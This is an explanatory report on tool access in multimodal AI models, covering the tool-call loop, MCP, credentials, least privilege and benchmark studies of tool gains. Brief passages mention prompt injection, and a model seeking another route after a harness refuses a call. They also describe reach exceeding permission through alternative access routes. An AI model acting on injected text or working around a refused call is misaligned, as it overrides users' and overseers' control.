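# Tool access in multimodal AI models: capability gains and oversight

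## How a multimodal model calls a tool

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text. On its own it can only produce output, mostly text, for somebody to read. Developers extend it by connecting it to tools, which are programs outside the model such as image editors, search engines, code interpreters and email services. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names the tool and gives its arguments. The software around the model, known as the harness, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. A model and its harness are together called an agent when they work through a task over several calls.

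Tools can make a model better at a task, and they can let it change something in the world. A tool often does only one of these. A zoom tool may help a model read a small label without changing anything in the world, while an email tool lets it write to strangers but doesn't help it read images. Researchers measure the improvement at a task as the tool gap, which is the model's accuracy with tools minus its accuracy without them, but no comparable single number exists for what tools let a model change.

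*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng et al., 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the call and its arguments. The model's own contribution is therefore always text. Anthropic's guide for developers building on Claude, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." If the model requests that a file be deleted, ordinary software has to carry out the deletion.

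### The tool-call loop

In a hypothetical example, a user photographs a dishwasher with a broken spray arm and asks an assistant to get a replacement. The assistant has a cropping tool, a web search tool and a connection to a parts shop, where the user has an account with a saved address and card.

Before the model starts on the request, the harness places the tool schemas in the model's input. A schema gives the tool's name, a plain-language description, and the arguments it accepts, with their types. For the cropping tool, the arguments might be an image and the corners of a rectangle. The model does not see the program behind the schema, but the schema may have appeared in its training. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for common jobs such as running shell commands and controlling a desktop. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than equivalent custom tools, because Claude's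 training included thousands of successful runs with them.

The model then writes a call piece by piece, as it does any other text. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two formats. Some models learn a separate pair of markers for every action, while others use one general pair around a JSON-like structure that names the tool (JSON is a common text format for labelled data). Each of Claude's calls contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. In the dishwasher example, the model writes a call to crop the image around the rating plate, the small label with the model number.

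Generation stops there and the harness takes over. It can check that the tool exists, that the arguments fit the schema and that the user has agreed to this sort of action. If the checks pass, it runs the tool. If the tool fails, the harness usually passes the error message back so that the model can correct the call, for example by changing a past date. The harness can also tell the model that a call was refused, and the model may then look for another way to finish the task.

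Next, the result enters the model's input. It may be text, structured data, audio or an image. Here it is an enlarged image of the rating plate, added alongside the original photograph. A result such as a web page or picture can also contain text from other people that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection.

With the result in hand, the model either writes another call or gives a final answer. The harness repeats the cycle for as long as the output ends in a tool call, and it can also break off, for instance at a limit on the number of rounds. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, write the choice at step *k* as

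a<sub>k</sub> ~ π(· | g, h<sub>k</sub>, m<sub>k</sub>)

where the action a<sub>k</sub> is a draw from the model's policy π (its probabilities over possible actions), given the goal g, the history of the interaction h<sub>k</sub> and any lasting memory m<sub>k</sub>. The action produces a new observation, which joins the history or the memory. Every later choice therefore depends on earlier results. If the model misreads the rating plate in the first round, the wrong number is still in the history when it comes to order.

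Control is divided fairly cleanly between the model and the harness. The model determines whether to call a tool, which one to call, what arguments to pass and when to stop making calls. The harness determines which tool schemas the model receives, whether each call runs, which credentials it uses, what is returned to the model and how many rounds of calls are allowed. Training the model can make bad calls rarer, but a check in the harness can block a bad call outright if the call passes through the check and the check detects the problem.

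Different parties can run different parts of the harness, though. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, in a loop that may repeat several times before the developer's application receives anything. By then the calls have usually finished, so an approval step inside the application would come too late. Anyone who wants to approve such calls needs Anthropic's cooperation or a tool that runs on the application's side.

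Early multimodal systems followed a fixed sequence of tool calls. In work by Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) and by Surís and colleagues (2023), a language model wrote a short program that called ready-made vision functions, and the program ran from beginning to end. Mokaria, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks*, use the term "delegated perception" for systems in which tools describe an image in words for a text model, a step that loses much of the visual information. Models that take in images directly avoided this loss, but developers still tended to fix the order of steps by hand. Yao and colleagues attribute the move away from fixed workflows to better reasoning and to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful outcomes, so that the model learns when a tool is worth calling. OpenAI's *Thinking with images*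 (2025) describes how o3 and o4-mini, released that April, could crop, zoom and rotate a user's image while reasoning, without a separate vision model. Both models have since left ChatGPT, but InfoQ's *Google Supercharges Gemini 3 Flash with Agentic Vision* (2026) reported that Google had added a version of the technique to Gemini 3 Flash, which plans, writes Python code to manipulate the image and then examines the result.

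### Three kinds of tool

A multimodal model's tools can usefully be grouped by what a call does. Some show the model more of its input by cropping, zooming, rotating or recognising printed text. Others, such as search engines and calculators, supply information or calculations that the input lacks. The rest change something outside the model by sending a message, buying an item, deleting a file or clicking a button.

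Published schemes classify tools slightly differently. Wang and colleagues divide them into perception, computation and action. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discussed the matter with about 140 experts at a workshop. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* divides tools into perception, reasoning and action. It also offers a second scheme, which classifies tools by whether they can only read, can write within constraints or can write freely, and by whether they work in a trusted environment. Neither source gives image tools a separate category. This report does because a search result can bring a stranger's instructions to the model, whereas a crop can do so only if the photograph already contained them. A search also sends the query to whoever runs the search engine.

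The categories are usable, but the boundaries between them are not always clear. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) had a language model sort 177,436 publicly available tools into perception, reasoning and action. When 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled a sample of 100, they agreed with the model 81% of the time. A smaller group of experts agreed with the model 72% of the time on whether a tool was narrow or general in purpose.

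Code execution fits all three kinds at once. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One command takes a square root, another reads a list of names, a third inserts a new record, and a single command can do all of this together. Python is even more flexible. In *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, Doshi describes using code to zoom in on a detail such as the serial number on a microchip, but a code interpreter with network access and a password can also place an order. The same is true of computer use, in which the model operates software through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. A click may open a menu or confirm a payment, but in both cases the call is little more than a pair of screen coordinates. With tools like these, the harness can infer very little from the tool's name, so it has to examine the arguments, and for a click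 it also has to know what was on the screen.

### Where a wrong answer becomes a wrong act

If the model misreads 4180 on the dishwasher's rating plate as 4130, it carries the error through the rest of the task. OpenAI acknowledged this kind of misreading when it launched o3, saying that the model can make the right tool calls and still misinterpret what it sees.

| Call | Kind of tool | Effect of the misread number |
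|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the rating plate | Shows more of the input | The model carries on with 4130 |
| Search for a spray arm that fits | Supplies information | The results describe a part for another machine |
| Add the part to a basket | Changes something outside | The wrong item waits in the basket, unpaid |
| **Place the order** | **Changes something outside** | **The shop charges the card and ships the wrong part** |

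The error arises at the first call but doesn't lead to a wrong order until the last. If the assistant had stopped after the search and reported the part number, the user would have had a wrong answer but could have corrected it by looking at the dishwasher. Once the order goes through, fixing the mistake means cancelling the order or returning the part.

Adding an item to the basket alters a record on the shop's computers, so by a strict reading the assistant has already acted on the world at that step, though hardly anybody would mind. It differs from the later call in how much it commits the user to and how easily someone can undo it. Participants in the NIST workshop suggested severity and reversibility as separate grounds for classifying tools. Chen and colleagues expect errors to become harder to undo as agents move from computers to robots, because robots' actions are physical.

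Checking the order against its schema would not reveal the mistake either, because the part exists, the price is correct and the call is well formed. To catch it, a person or program would have to compare the order with the photograph. A better zoom tool would make misreadings less likely, but any that remained would have equally serious consequences.

### MCP, credentials and trajectories

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to services. Without a common standard, developers would have to write a separate connection between every agent and every service. A service such as the parts shop runs an MCP server, a small program that offers the service's tools in a uniform format. The agent's software sends one kind of request to list the tools and another to call one. Stein found 19,388 such servers on public sites by early 2026.

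The Model Context Protocol requires some safety measures and only recommends others. *Tools* (2026), the part of its specification that covers tools, requires servers to validate inputs and control access. It also requires the agent's software to treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. But it only recommends, with the word "should", that a human be able to deny a call, so an agent can follow the protocol and still place orders with nobody watching.

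MCP also keeps no session between calls. In the specification's shopping example, one call creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model has to include in each later call. Knowing the identifier should not be enough to use the basket. Where users log in, the server should use a credential to check on every call that the caller has a right to the basket.

A credential is a password, token or key that a service uses to identify on whose authority a request is made. The harness or the tool's server can hold the credential and attach it to the call, so the model doesn't need access to it. The parts shop treats an order sent with the user's token as the user's order, and cannot tell from the token alone whether the user chose the part or a model misread a label. Credentials can also determine which tools an agent finds, since the Model Context Protocol allows a server to list only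 the tools the caller is authorised to use.

The trajectory is the full record of a task, including its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. For the dishwasher, it would contain the photograph, the enlarged label, the search query and the order. If the wrong part arrived, someone could check the trajectory and see that the label read 4180 but the next call used 4130. The trajectory covers only what passes through the harness, so it would include the shop's confirmation but not what the warehouse did next. The experts at the NIST workshop noted that some tools would need new methods to observe their effects.

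### Capability, reach and permission

A model's capability, reach and permission vary independently. Capability is the model's skill, which in the dishwasher case means being able to read the label and find the right part. Reach is everything the model could read or change with its tools, credentials and network access. Here it includes the whole shop account, with the saved card, address and past orders. Permission is what the user, or the organisation responsible, has allowed for this task, in this case the purchase of one spray arm.

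Computer security uses some of these words more narrowly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an operation on a resource that the system authorises, regardless of what the user intended. Its term "effective authority", the set of operations that an agent can cause a system to carry out, is close in meaning to reach. The paper gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. When a user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools. A common type of access token gives it roughly 40, including 16 that can make changes, and works on all the repositories open to that user. The principle of least privilege would limit this reach to what the task needs.

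Removing a tool does not always cut off the access it gave a model. Stein points out that ChatGPT could get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code interpreter with the right access token. A developer who removes only the dedicated tool leaves the other two routes open.

What a model can do depends on both its capability and its reach. A weak model with access to an account that has a saved card can buy the wrong part, while a very capable model whose only tool is a calculator can mislead its user but cannot buy anything itself. If the weak model improves and its reach stays the same, it will order the wrong part less often, but it will also become better at using everything else in the account, including things the user never meant it to use.

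## Measuring what image tools add

Developers usually report a multimodal model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, with its tools switched on. If it beats an older model, the improvement may not be due to the tools, as an example in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows. An agent has to name the material of a glove in a street-food photograph. It writes a few lines of Python, runs them and answers. But the code only reloads and displays the original photograph, without cropping or enlarging it, and a model with no tools gets the answer right at the first attempt.

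A model's score can rise for reasons other than the tool. Training a model to use an image tool also gives it practice at reading images, so it may improve even with the tool switched off. Some answers change from wrong to right by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. A tool call can also lead a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right, so the score with tools shows only the net effect. To separate these effects, researchers have to test the same model on the same questions with and without tools, and check which answers changed.

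### The tool gap and its four terms

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the tool gap, G, into four terms. The test without tools divides the questions into those the model solves (S) and those it fails (F). Accuracy without tools is P(S), the share of questions in S.

When the model answers again with tools available, it gets some of the failed questions right and some of the solved questions wrong. Its new accuracy is

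P(S) + P(F) · P(right | F) − P(S) · P(wrong | S)

where P(right | F) is the share of previously failed questions that it now gets right, and P(wrong | S) is the share of previously solved questions that it now gets wrong. Subtracting P(S), the accuracy without tools, leaves the gap:

G = P(F) · P(right | F) − P(S) · P(wrong | S)

In each group the model calls the tool on some questions and not on others. Splitting both parts of the formula that way gives the four terms:

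G = P(F) · P(call | F) · P(right | call, F) +<br>
P(F) · P(no call | F) · P(right | no call, F) −<br>
P(S) · P(call | S) · P(wrong | call, S) −<br>
P(S) · P(no call | S) · P(wrong | no call, S)

Ma and colleagues name these, in order, call gain, schema gain, call harm and schema harm. Two of the names use "schema" because a model that makes no call still has the tool's schema in its input, and the extra text may affect its answer. But Ma and colleagues warn against treating the no-call terms as a pure effect of the schema.

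In an invented case, a model answers 100 questions and solves 60 of them without tools. With tools available, its answers change as follows:

| | After a call | Without a call |
|---|---|---|
| Failures corrected | 10 | 1 |
| Successes broken | 4 | 1 |

The model now solves 60 + 11 − 5 = 66 questions, so the tool gap is +6 points. A model that corrected 26 failures and failed 20 questions it had previously solved would have the same gap, but would use the tool far less reliably.

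Each term is the product of three quantities: the size of the group, how often the model calls the tool there, and how often a given outcome follows. If the model in the example called its tool on 25 of the 40 failed questions, its call gain would be 0.40 × 0.625 × 0.40 = 0.10, or 10 points. If further training raised its accuracy without tools to 80%, only 20 failures would remain. At the same call rate and success rate, the call gain would drop to 5 points, even though the model would be no worse at using the tool.

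### Training a model to crop and zoom

Ma and colleagues applied this method to a very common image tool, which crops a rectangle out of an image and enlarges it. They trained two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen3-VL-8B had earlier training with the tool, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not. They used reinforcement learning on about 15,000 questions and rewarded only correct final answers. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, every 80 training steps and tested each checkpoint with and without the tool on six benchmarks of questions about small details in images.

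| | Qwen2.5-VL before | Qwen2.5-VL after | Qwen3-VL before | Qwen3-VL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy with the tool | 41.9% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 74.2% |
| Tool gap, in points | −6.4 | +2.0 | +8.2 | +4.9 |
| Calls on failed questions that led to a right answer | 9.7% | 13.2% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| Calls on solved questions that led to a wrong answer | 39.8% | 4.4% | 15.7% | 6.8% |

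Both models improved a great deal, mostly in ways that did not depend on the tool. Qwen2.5-VL gained about 23 points with the tool available and 15 without it. Most of that difference only made up for an initial deficit, because the model had started out scoring more than six points lower with the tool than without it. Qwen3-VL improved faster without the tool than with it, so the gap between its two scores shrank.

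Ma and colleagues measured each model's drift, the change in its accuracy since the start of training. Drift with the tool equals drift without it plus the change in the tool gap. They added up the absolute size of both parts over all the checkpoints and calculated the tool's share of the total. It was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, with fairly wide margins of error (roughly 0.20 to 0.41 and 0.10 to 0.31). The calculation ignores direction, so a shrinking gap counts as much as a growing one. Qwen3-VL's gap shrank, so its share of 0.22 does not mean that the tool produced 22% of the improvement.

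A separate experiment supports the view that most of the learning had little to do with cropping. Ma and colleagues trained both models again without any tool. When tested without tools, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively.

Training mainly reduced the harm from tool use. At the start, about 40% of Qwen2.5-VL's calls on questions it could already solve ended in a wrong answer, and by the end fewer than 5% did. Its success at correcting failures barely changed. That comparison is slightly unfair to the trained model, because the questions it still fails are harder than the ones it failed at first. Ma and colleagues also followed the original set of failures and found that the success rate of calls on those questions rose substantially. It improved little on the questions that the model continued to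 fail without the tool.

The researchers then examined by hand the stubborn questions that Qwen2.5-VL also got wrong with the tool available. In a sample of 100 where the model had not called the tool, they judged that it should have done so in 82. In the 99 cases where it did call the tool, it cropped the wrong area in 52. In 37, the crop contained the answer but the model still got it wrong, and in the other 10, the detail was still too small or unclear after zooming.

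A model may correct its answer after a call without any help from the crop. Human judges and Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, reviewed the 269 corrections that the two trained models made after a call. They agreed that the crop had helped in 93% of Qwen3-VL's cases but only 63% of Qwen2.5-VL's. The call gain is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the tool's contribution.

### The cost of showing the schema

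Ma and colleagues also tested the models with the tool's schema in the input but did not allow them to call the tool. Accuracy was 5.8 points lower for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points lower for Qwen3-VL than without the schema. The starting accuracies in this test, 48.4% and 53.0%, match the models' accuracies before the new training, so the losses apply to those earlier checkpoints.

Most of Qwen3-VL's 13-point loss probably came from the ban on tool calls rather than from displaying the schema. The model had already learned to rely on cropping, and this test showed it the schema but blocked it from calling the tool. In the ordinary test, where calls were optional, the schema gain and schema harm were each only about one point.

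Qwen2.5-VL is a better example of a tool schema lowering performance. It scored about 42% with the schema present, whether or not it could call the tool, and 48.4% without the schema. Training reduced this effect, so a developer who measures it on an untrained model may overestimate how large it will be after training.

### Problems solved with and without tools

Guo and colleagues studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents with a more flexible tool. Both write and run Python code, which lets them edit images and do calculations. The researchers tested each agent on 15 benchmarks covering photographs, printed text, charts and mathematics, first as released and then with a prompt that forbade code.

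An agent that learned to work with code might be at a disadvantage if code is suddenly banned, so Guo and colleagues built another model for comparison, the Pure-Text Reasoner. They trained it on questions from the same pool as DeepEyesV2's, after rewriting the worked solutions to remove every tool call. The two sets of training data do not match exactly, because they also filtered the questions and used a different model to write the new solutions.

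Neither agent did consistently better with its tools. DeepEyesV2 scored higher with code than without it on TreeBench, a test of detailed visual reasoning (41.5% against 33.1%), and on the chart benchmark ChartQA (88.1% against 83.3%), but lower on the mathematics benchmark WeMath (37.8% against 43.1%). The Pure-Text Reasoner beat DeepEyesV2 on TreeBench and WeMath.

Similar scores could still come from solving different problems, so Guo and colleagues checked the overlap. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, 93.2% could also be solved by the agent without tools, by the Pure-Text Reasoner, or by both. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

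Those percentages favor the no-tool side, because a problem counts if either of two models solves it without tools. If we count only problems that the same agent solves with code forbidden, the individual benchmark results give an overlap of about 85% for DeepEyesV2 and 91% for Thyme. Thyme's overlap is also weak evidence about its tools, because it hardly used them. It made tool calls on 804 questions across the 15 benchmarks, so most of the problems it solved "with tools" involved no tool call. DeepEyesV2 made calls on 28,144 questions, nearly all of them.

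The questions on which the agents did call a tool are more informative. This table compares each agent's answers on those questions with its answers when code was forbidden:

| | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong both times | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Wrong only with tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

Repairs and new errors almost cancel out. Some of both are probably due to chance, since the agents' answers can vary between runs. The balance also differed between benchmarks. On TreeBench, 19.3% of DeepEyesV2's calls coincided with a repair and 10.9% with a new error. On OCRBench, which tests the reading of printed text, 1.3% coincided with a repair and 6.5% with a new error.

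Guo and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, label what each call contributed, and people checked 40% of the labels. On printed text, 63.6% of DeepEyesV2's calls merely confirmed what it had already worked out. On photographs, 63.7% failed or added nothing. Calls appeared more useful in mathematics, where 40.4% supplied new and correct information that the agent then used. But of the questions where calls received this label, across all subjects, DeepEyesV2 could solve 59.7% without code, so it did not need the new information. The other 40.3% are the best candidates for real gains from the tool.

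### Keeping only the call or only the result

Guo and colleagues also tested which part of a tool call affects the final answer. In one version of the record, they kept the agent's code but replaced the result with a blank. In the other, they removed the code and kept the result. The agent then wrote its answer from the edited record.

For DeepEyesV2, the code mattered more than the result on ChartQA. The model scored 88.1% with the full record, 87.1% with only the code, and 80.2% with only the result. Writing the code may make the model work through the problem, so that it has mostly settled on an answer before the code runs. Or the model may be confused by a result with no code before it. The results still helped on MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematical diagrams, where blanking them lowered the score from 52.2% to 48.0%.

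Guo and colleagues report the opposite pattern for Thyme, whose answers stayed slightly closer to the originals when they kept the result. But the differences are tiny. On mathematics, Thyme's answers matched the originals in correctness 89.6% of the time with only the result and 88.8% with only the code. Thyme had called a tool on fewer than 1% of those questions, so most of the disagreement must have come from something other than the edits, perhaps ordinary variation between runs.

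### Rewarding calls only when they are needed

Training often encourages needless tool calls, or at least does nothing to discourage them. In the reinforcement learning these studies use, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above the average for that question. If only the final answer counts, a correct answer after five needless crops scores the same as one after none. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting habit "blind tool invocation" and reports that many open agents call tools on more than 80% of questions. Each call takes time, and an irrelevant result can introduce errors into the model's reasoning.

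Rewarding the model for successful calls does not solve the problem. Ma and colleagues tried a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that included a call. Qwen2.5-VL then called its tool more often on both easy and hard questions, which corrected more wrong answers but also made more correct answers wrong.

Penalizing each tool call also has drawbacks. Yan and colleagues argue that a large penalty discourages useful calls, while a small one has little effect because the difference in reward between right and wrong answers is much bigger. A wrong answer with no calls might earn as much reward as a right answer with many.

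Their alternative scores accuracy and efficiency separately. A correct answer earns an efficiency score of 1/(T + 1), where T is the number of tool calls, so it gets 1 with no calls, 0.5 with one and 0.25 with three. A wrong answer gets an efficiency score of 0. Training compares efficiency scores only among correct attempts at the same question, and only if there are at least two. Early in training, when the model answers few questions correctly, it therefore learns mostly from the accuracy score.

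Yan and colleagues used this method to train Metis, an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B that can run code and search for text or images. They report that it called tools 2% of the time, compared with 98% after standard training. It also scored 2.4 points higher than the standard version on V\* Bench, a test of finding small details in photographs, and 3.1 points higher on questions that require reasoning about scientific charts. The weight on efficiency needed careful tuning, because raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered the V\* Bench score below that of standard training. Both versions had access to tools, so the comparison shows the effect of the training method but doesn't measure the tool gap.

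*Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ties the reward more directly to whether the model needed the tool. Its model, also based on Qwen3-VL-8B, makes eight attempts at each training question. A correct answer without code earns 1. A correct answer with code also earns 1 if none of the eight attempts succeeded without code, and 0.25 otherwise. Wrong answers earn 0, and a small additional reward covers formatting. The partial credit keeps the model from learning that code is always a mistake.

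If all eight attempts fail, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplies a hint that describes useful steps without giving the answer. Beacon tries again with the hint. The training then removes the hint from the input, so Beacon learns to take those steps without it.

Wang and colleagues tested Beacon and four other agents with and without tools on five benchmarks, averaging over five runs to reduce the effect of chance. They counted a question as easy for an agent if the agent answered it correctly in at least four of five attempts without tools, and as hard if the agent did so in at most one.

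| Agent | Tool gap, in points | Tool use on easy questions | Tool use on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme | +0.73 | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepEyesV2 | +0.83 | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| CodeV | +0.31 | 22.5% | 14.8% |
| Metis | −0.54 | 27.3% | 32.6% |
| Beacon | +1.96 | 77.1% | 94.8% |

Beacon had the largest tool gap and adjusted its tool use to question difficulty more than the others did. It still used code in 77.1% of its answers to easy questions, which is a lot for a model trained to avoid needless calls. Thyme and CodeV used tools less on hard questions than on easy ones.

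Metis scored slightly lower with its tools than without them, and it used them far more often than the 2% its developers reported. Some of the benchmarks differed from the developers', and Wang and colleagues had slightly changed the agents' prompts to allow tools without requiring them. Wang and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own model. Metis still had the second-highest accuracy of the five agents with tools and the highest without them. Its training seems to have improved the model without making its tools very useful.

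The gap between a model's accuracy with and without tools means little unless both accuracies are reported, as Beacon's results show. With the new reward but no hints, Beacon scored 53.25% with tools and 52.24% without, a gap of about one point. Adding the hints nearly doubled the gap, but accuracy with tools rose by only 0.28 points, while accuracy without them fell by 0.67. Most of the increase in the gap therefore came from Beacon getting worse without tools.

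### Small models and easy benchmarks

All the agents in these experiments are small open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The experiments did not measure the tool gap for any leading commercial model. A stronger model might place its crops better or read the original image well enough not to need them. The experiments also covered few tools. Ma and colleagues tested only cropping, and the other studies relied mainly on Python, with search added for Metis. Looking up a fact missing from the image is quite different from enlarging a detail the agent could already make out.

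The choice of benchmark also limits how large a gap can be. Tools can correct only the answers that a model gets wrong without them, so an agent that scores 83.3% on ChartQA without tools can gain at most 16.7 points. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, only 0.7% of the OCRBench questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools were missed by both no-tool models. On MathVision, a much harder mathematics benchmark, the share was 25.7%. Harder questions leave more room for tools to help, but also for luck, because a model that solves a question only occasionally may happen to solve it on the run with tools. Repeating the tests with and without tools several times, as Wang and colleagues did, makes it easier to distinguish real gains from luck.

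## Gains from combining image tools, search and code

The five small agents that Wang and colleagues compared gained at most two points from their tools. Those agents mainly edited pictures and ran calculations, and enlarging a picture can't give a model facts that the picture doesn't contain. Many everyday requests need outside facts. For example, a model has to look up the product to price a new floor from photographs.

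Leading models can gain more on tasks of this kind. In the most direct comparison available, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 18.2% of a set of difficult tasks with no tools and 27.3% with image tools, search and code. Most of that gain came from search. Image tools alone added about two points, about the same as for the best of the small agents.

### How one misreading spoils the later steps

The flooring problem comes from *AgentVista* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 209 tasks built around real photographs, screenshots and diagrams. The agent has to match a flooring style across several pictures, check which room the user means, find the product's specifications online and calculate the total cost.

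Cropping helps the model compare the floors, search finds the price and how much floor a box covers, and code does the arithmetic. If the room measures 23 square metres and each box covers 2.2 square metres and costs $48, the user needs 11 boxes, for $528. If the model picks a similar-looking floor at the start, search may return accurate details of the wrong product, and the code will multiply them correctly. Similarly, *The Trinity* (2026), a paper on agents that work through long tasks, points out that a forgotten constraint can spread through later steps.

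A rough formula shows how much this matters:

P(right answer) = r × f × c

In a simple account, a model's accuracy is r × f × c, where r is the chance of reading the image correctly, f is the chance of finding the right facts after a correct reading, and c is the chance of then calculating correctly. If c is 1 and search raises f from 0.2 to 0.9, a model that reads half of the images correctly improves from 10% to 45%, and one that reads 80% correctly improves from 16% to 72%. On this account, better reading makes search more valuable, and search cannot raise accuracy above r.

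### Removing tools from the same model

Su and colleagues gave agents web search, image search, a tool for opening web pages, and a code interpreter that could also edit images. They tested two models from 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some or all of these tools removed. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
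|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18% (38 tasks) | 13.40% (28 tasks) |
| Image tools only | 20.10% (42 tasks) | 17.22% (36 tasks) |
| Search only | 26.32% (55 tasks) | 13.40% (28 tasks) |
| All | 27.27% (57 tasks) | 17.70% (37 tasks) |

Gemini benefited mostly from search and Claude only from image tools. The results only weakly support Su and colleagues' conclusion that combining the two is valuable. With the full set of tools, Gemini solved two more tasks than with search alone, and Claude solved one more than with image tools alone. These gains are surprisingly small, given that the researchers had kept only tasks that seemed to require at least two kinds of tool.

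They explain the difference between the models by saying that Gemini sees well enough to search straight from the original image, while Claude depends more on manipulating it. This partly agrees with the formula. But if poor reading were Claude's only problem, search should have become useful once Claude also had image tools, and it added just one task. Claude may still have misread the images after zooming in, or it may have searched badly.

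Some of these differences could easily be chance. In another experiment, Su and colleagues sampled up to 16 attempts per task from Gemini 3 Flash, a related model, and scored one attempt picked at random. Accuracy ranged from 17.1% to 21.1% depending on how many attempts they sampled. That 4-point spread is almost as large as Claude's tool gap of 4.3 points, though less than half of Gemini 3 Pro's 9.1. The totals are also net figures, so the four-term decomposition of gains and harms can't be calculated from them.

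The researchers' choice of tasks probably makes the gaps larger than they would be on ordinary requests. They ran an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools and removed the tasks it solved. Gemini 3 Pro still solved 38 of the remaining tasks without tools, one more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved with the full set of tools. On these tasks, switching to a better model helped at least as much as giving a weaker one all the tools.

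Visual misidentification was the most common cause of failure in all four models whose errors Su and colleagues examined, followed by made-up facts. Gemini 3 Flash assigned the error labels, so the exact proportions are uncertain. The agents often zoomed in on the right part of the picture but misread it because the image was blurry or the clue was subtle.

### VisualToolBench's rising scores

VisualToolBench focuses more on editing images. *Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 1,204 questions in science and engineering, medicine, finance, sports and general subjects. About half are single questions and the rest are conversations with several turns. In one example from Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, the model has to solve a structural engineering problem from a messy, hand-drawn notebook diagram.

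According to Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* page, models get six tools, including image processing in Python, a general Python interpreter, web search and a calculator. They can make up to 20 tool calls per task, although people usually needed fewer than five. OpenAI's o4-mini compares each answer with a list of requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets all the critical ones. Its grades agree with human graders' about 88% of the time. To make the test hard, the developers kept only questions that at least two of three leading models failed.

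At publication in October 2025, the best model, a reasoning version of GPT-5, passed 18.68% of the tasks. The later conference abstract of *Beyond Seeing* gives Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate as 27.39%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 now leads the public table with 44.77%, compared with 29.17% for GPT-5.4. All these models had tools, so the scores alone don't show how much the tools contributed.

Scale Labs tested two of the older models with their tools removed and reports that GPT-5's performance drops "11-14%", whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's improves by 2.7%. The page does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes, or which of the benchmark's two scores they refer to. The standard version of GPT-5 passes about 17% of the tasks with tools, so a drop of 11 to 14 points would leave it at 3% to 6%, but a relative drop of 11% to 14% would leave it at about 15%. The test shows that GPT-5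 did better with tools and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not, but the reported figures don't establish how much GPT-5 gained.

Gemini 3 Pro gained nine points from tools on AgentVista, mostly from search, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's result does not mean that Gemini models can't use tools. But on the evidence so far, Google's models have gained little from editing images, which is most of what VisualToolBench tests.

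Visual perception errors account for 70% to 82% of failures on VisualToolBench. Making more tool calls did not reliably fix them. OpenAI's o3 made 16,116 calls but scored lower than GPT-5, which made 10,212.

### Checking each step in Agentic-MME

When an agent gives the wrong final answer, no one can tell from the score alone whether it cropped the wrong area, searched for the wrong thing or never used a tool. *Agentic-MME* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches more than 2,000 checkpoints to 418 tasks. Agents can use 13 image operations and four web tools.

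One of the hardest tasks starts with a photograph showing several brands. The agent must find the one founded in France after the Second World War, which is Dior, and identify the older brand to its right. It then has to look up the year the older brand was founded, work out which state joined the United States that year, and find the hourly minimum wage that state adopted in 2025, which is $15.

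The second brand is hard to read because the image is blurred and something covers part of the name. A crop reveals a few letters and a golden fleece emblem. The agent can search for companies that fit these clues, then check its best guess, Brooks Brothers, against the image. Search helps the agent read the picture here, which the formula above leaves out because it puts all the reading before the search.

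For steps that involve images, Wei and colleagues check two things separately: whether the agent used an image tool at the right point, and whether the resulting picture contained the necessary evidence. An agent that crops the wrong sign passes the first check and fails the second. For searches, they check the search terms and the intermediate answers. They also measure wasted effort:

Overthinking = max(0, A − H) / (H + 1)

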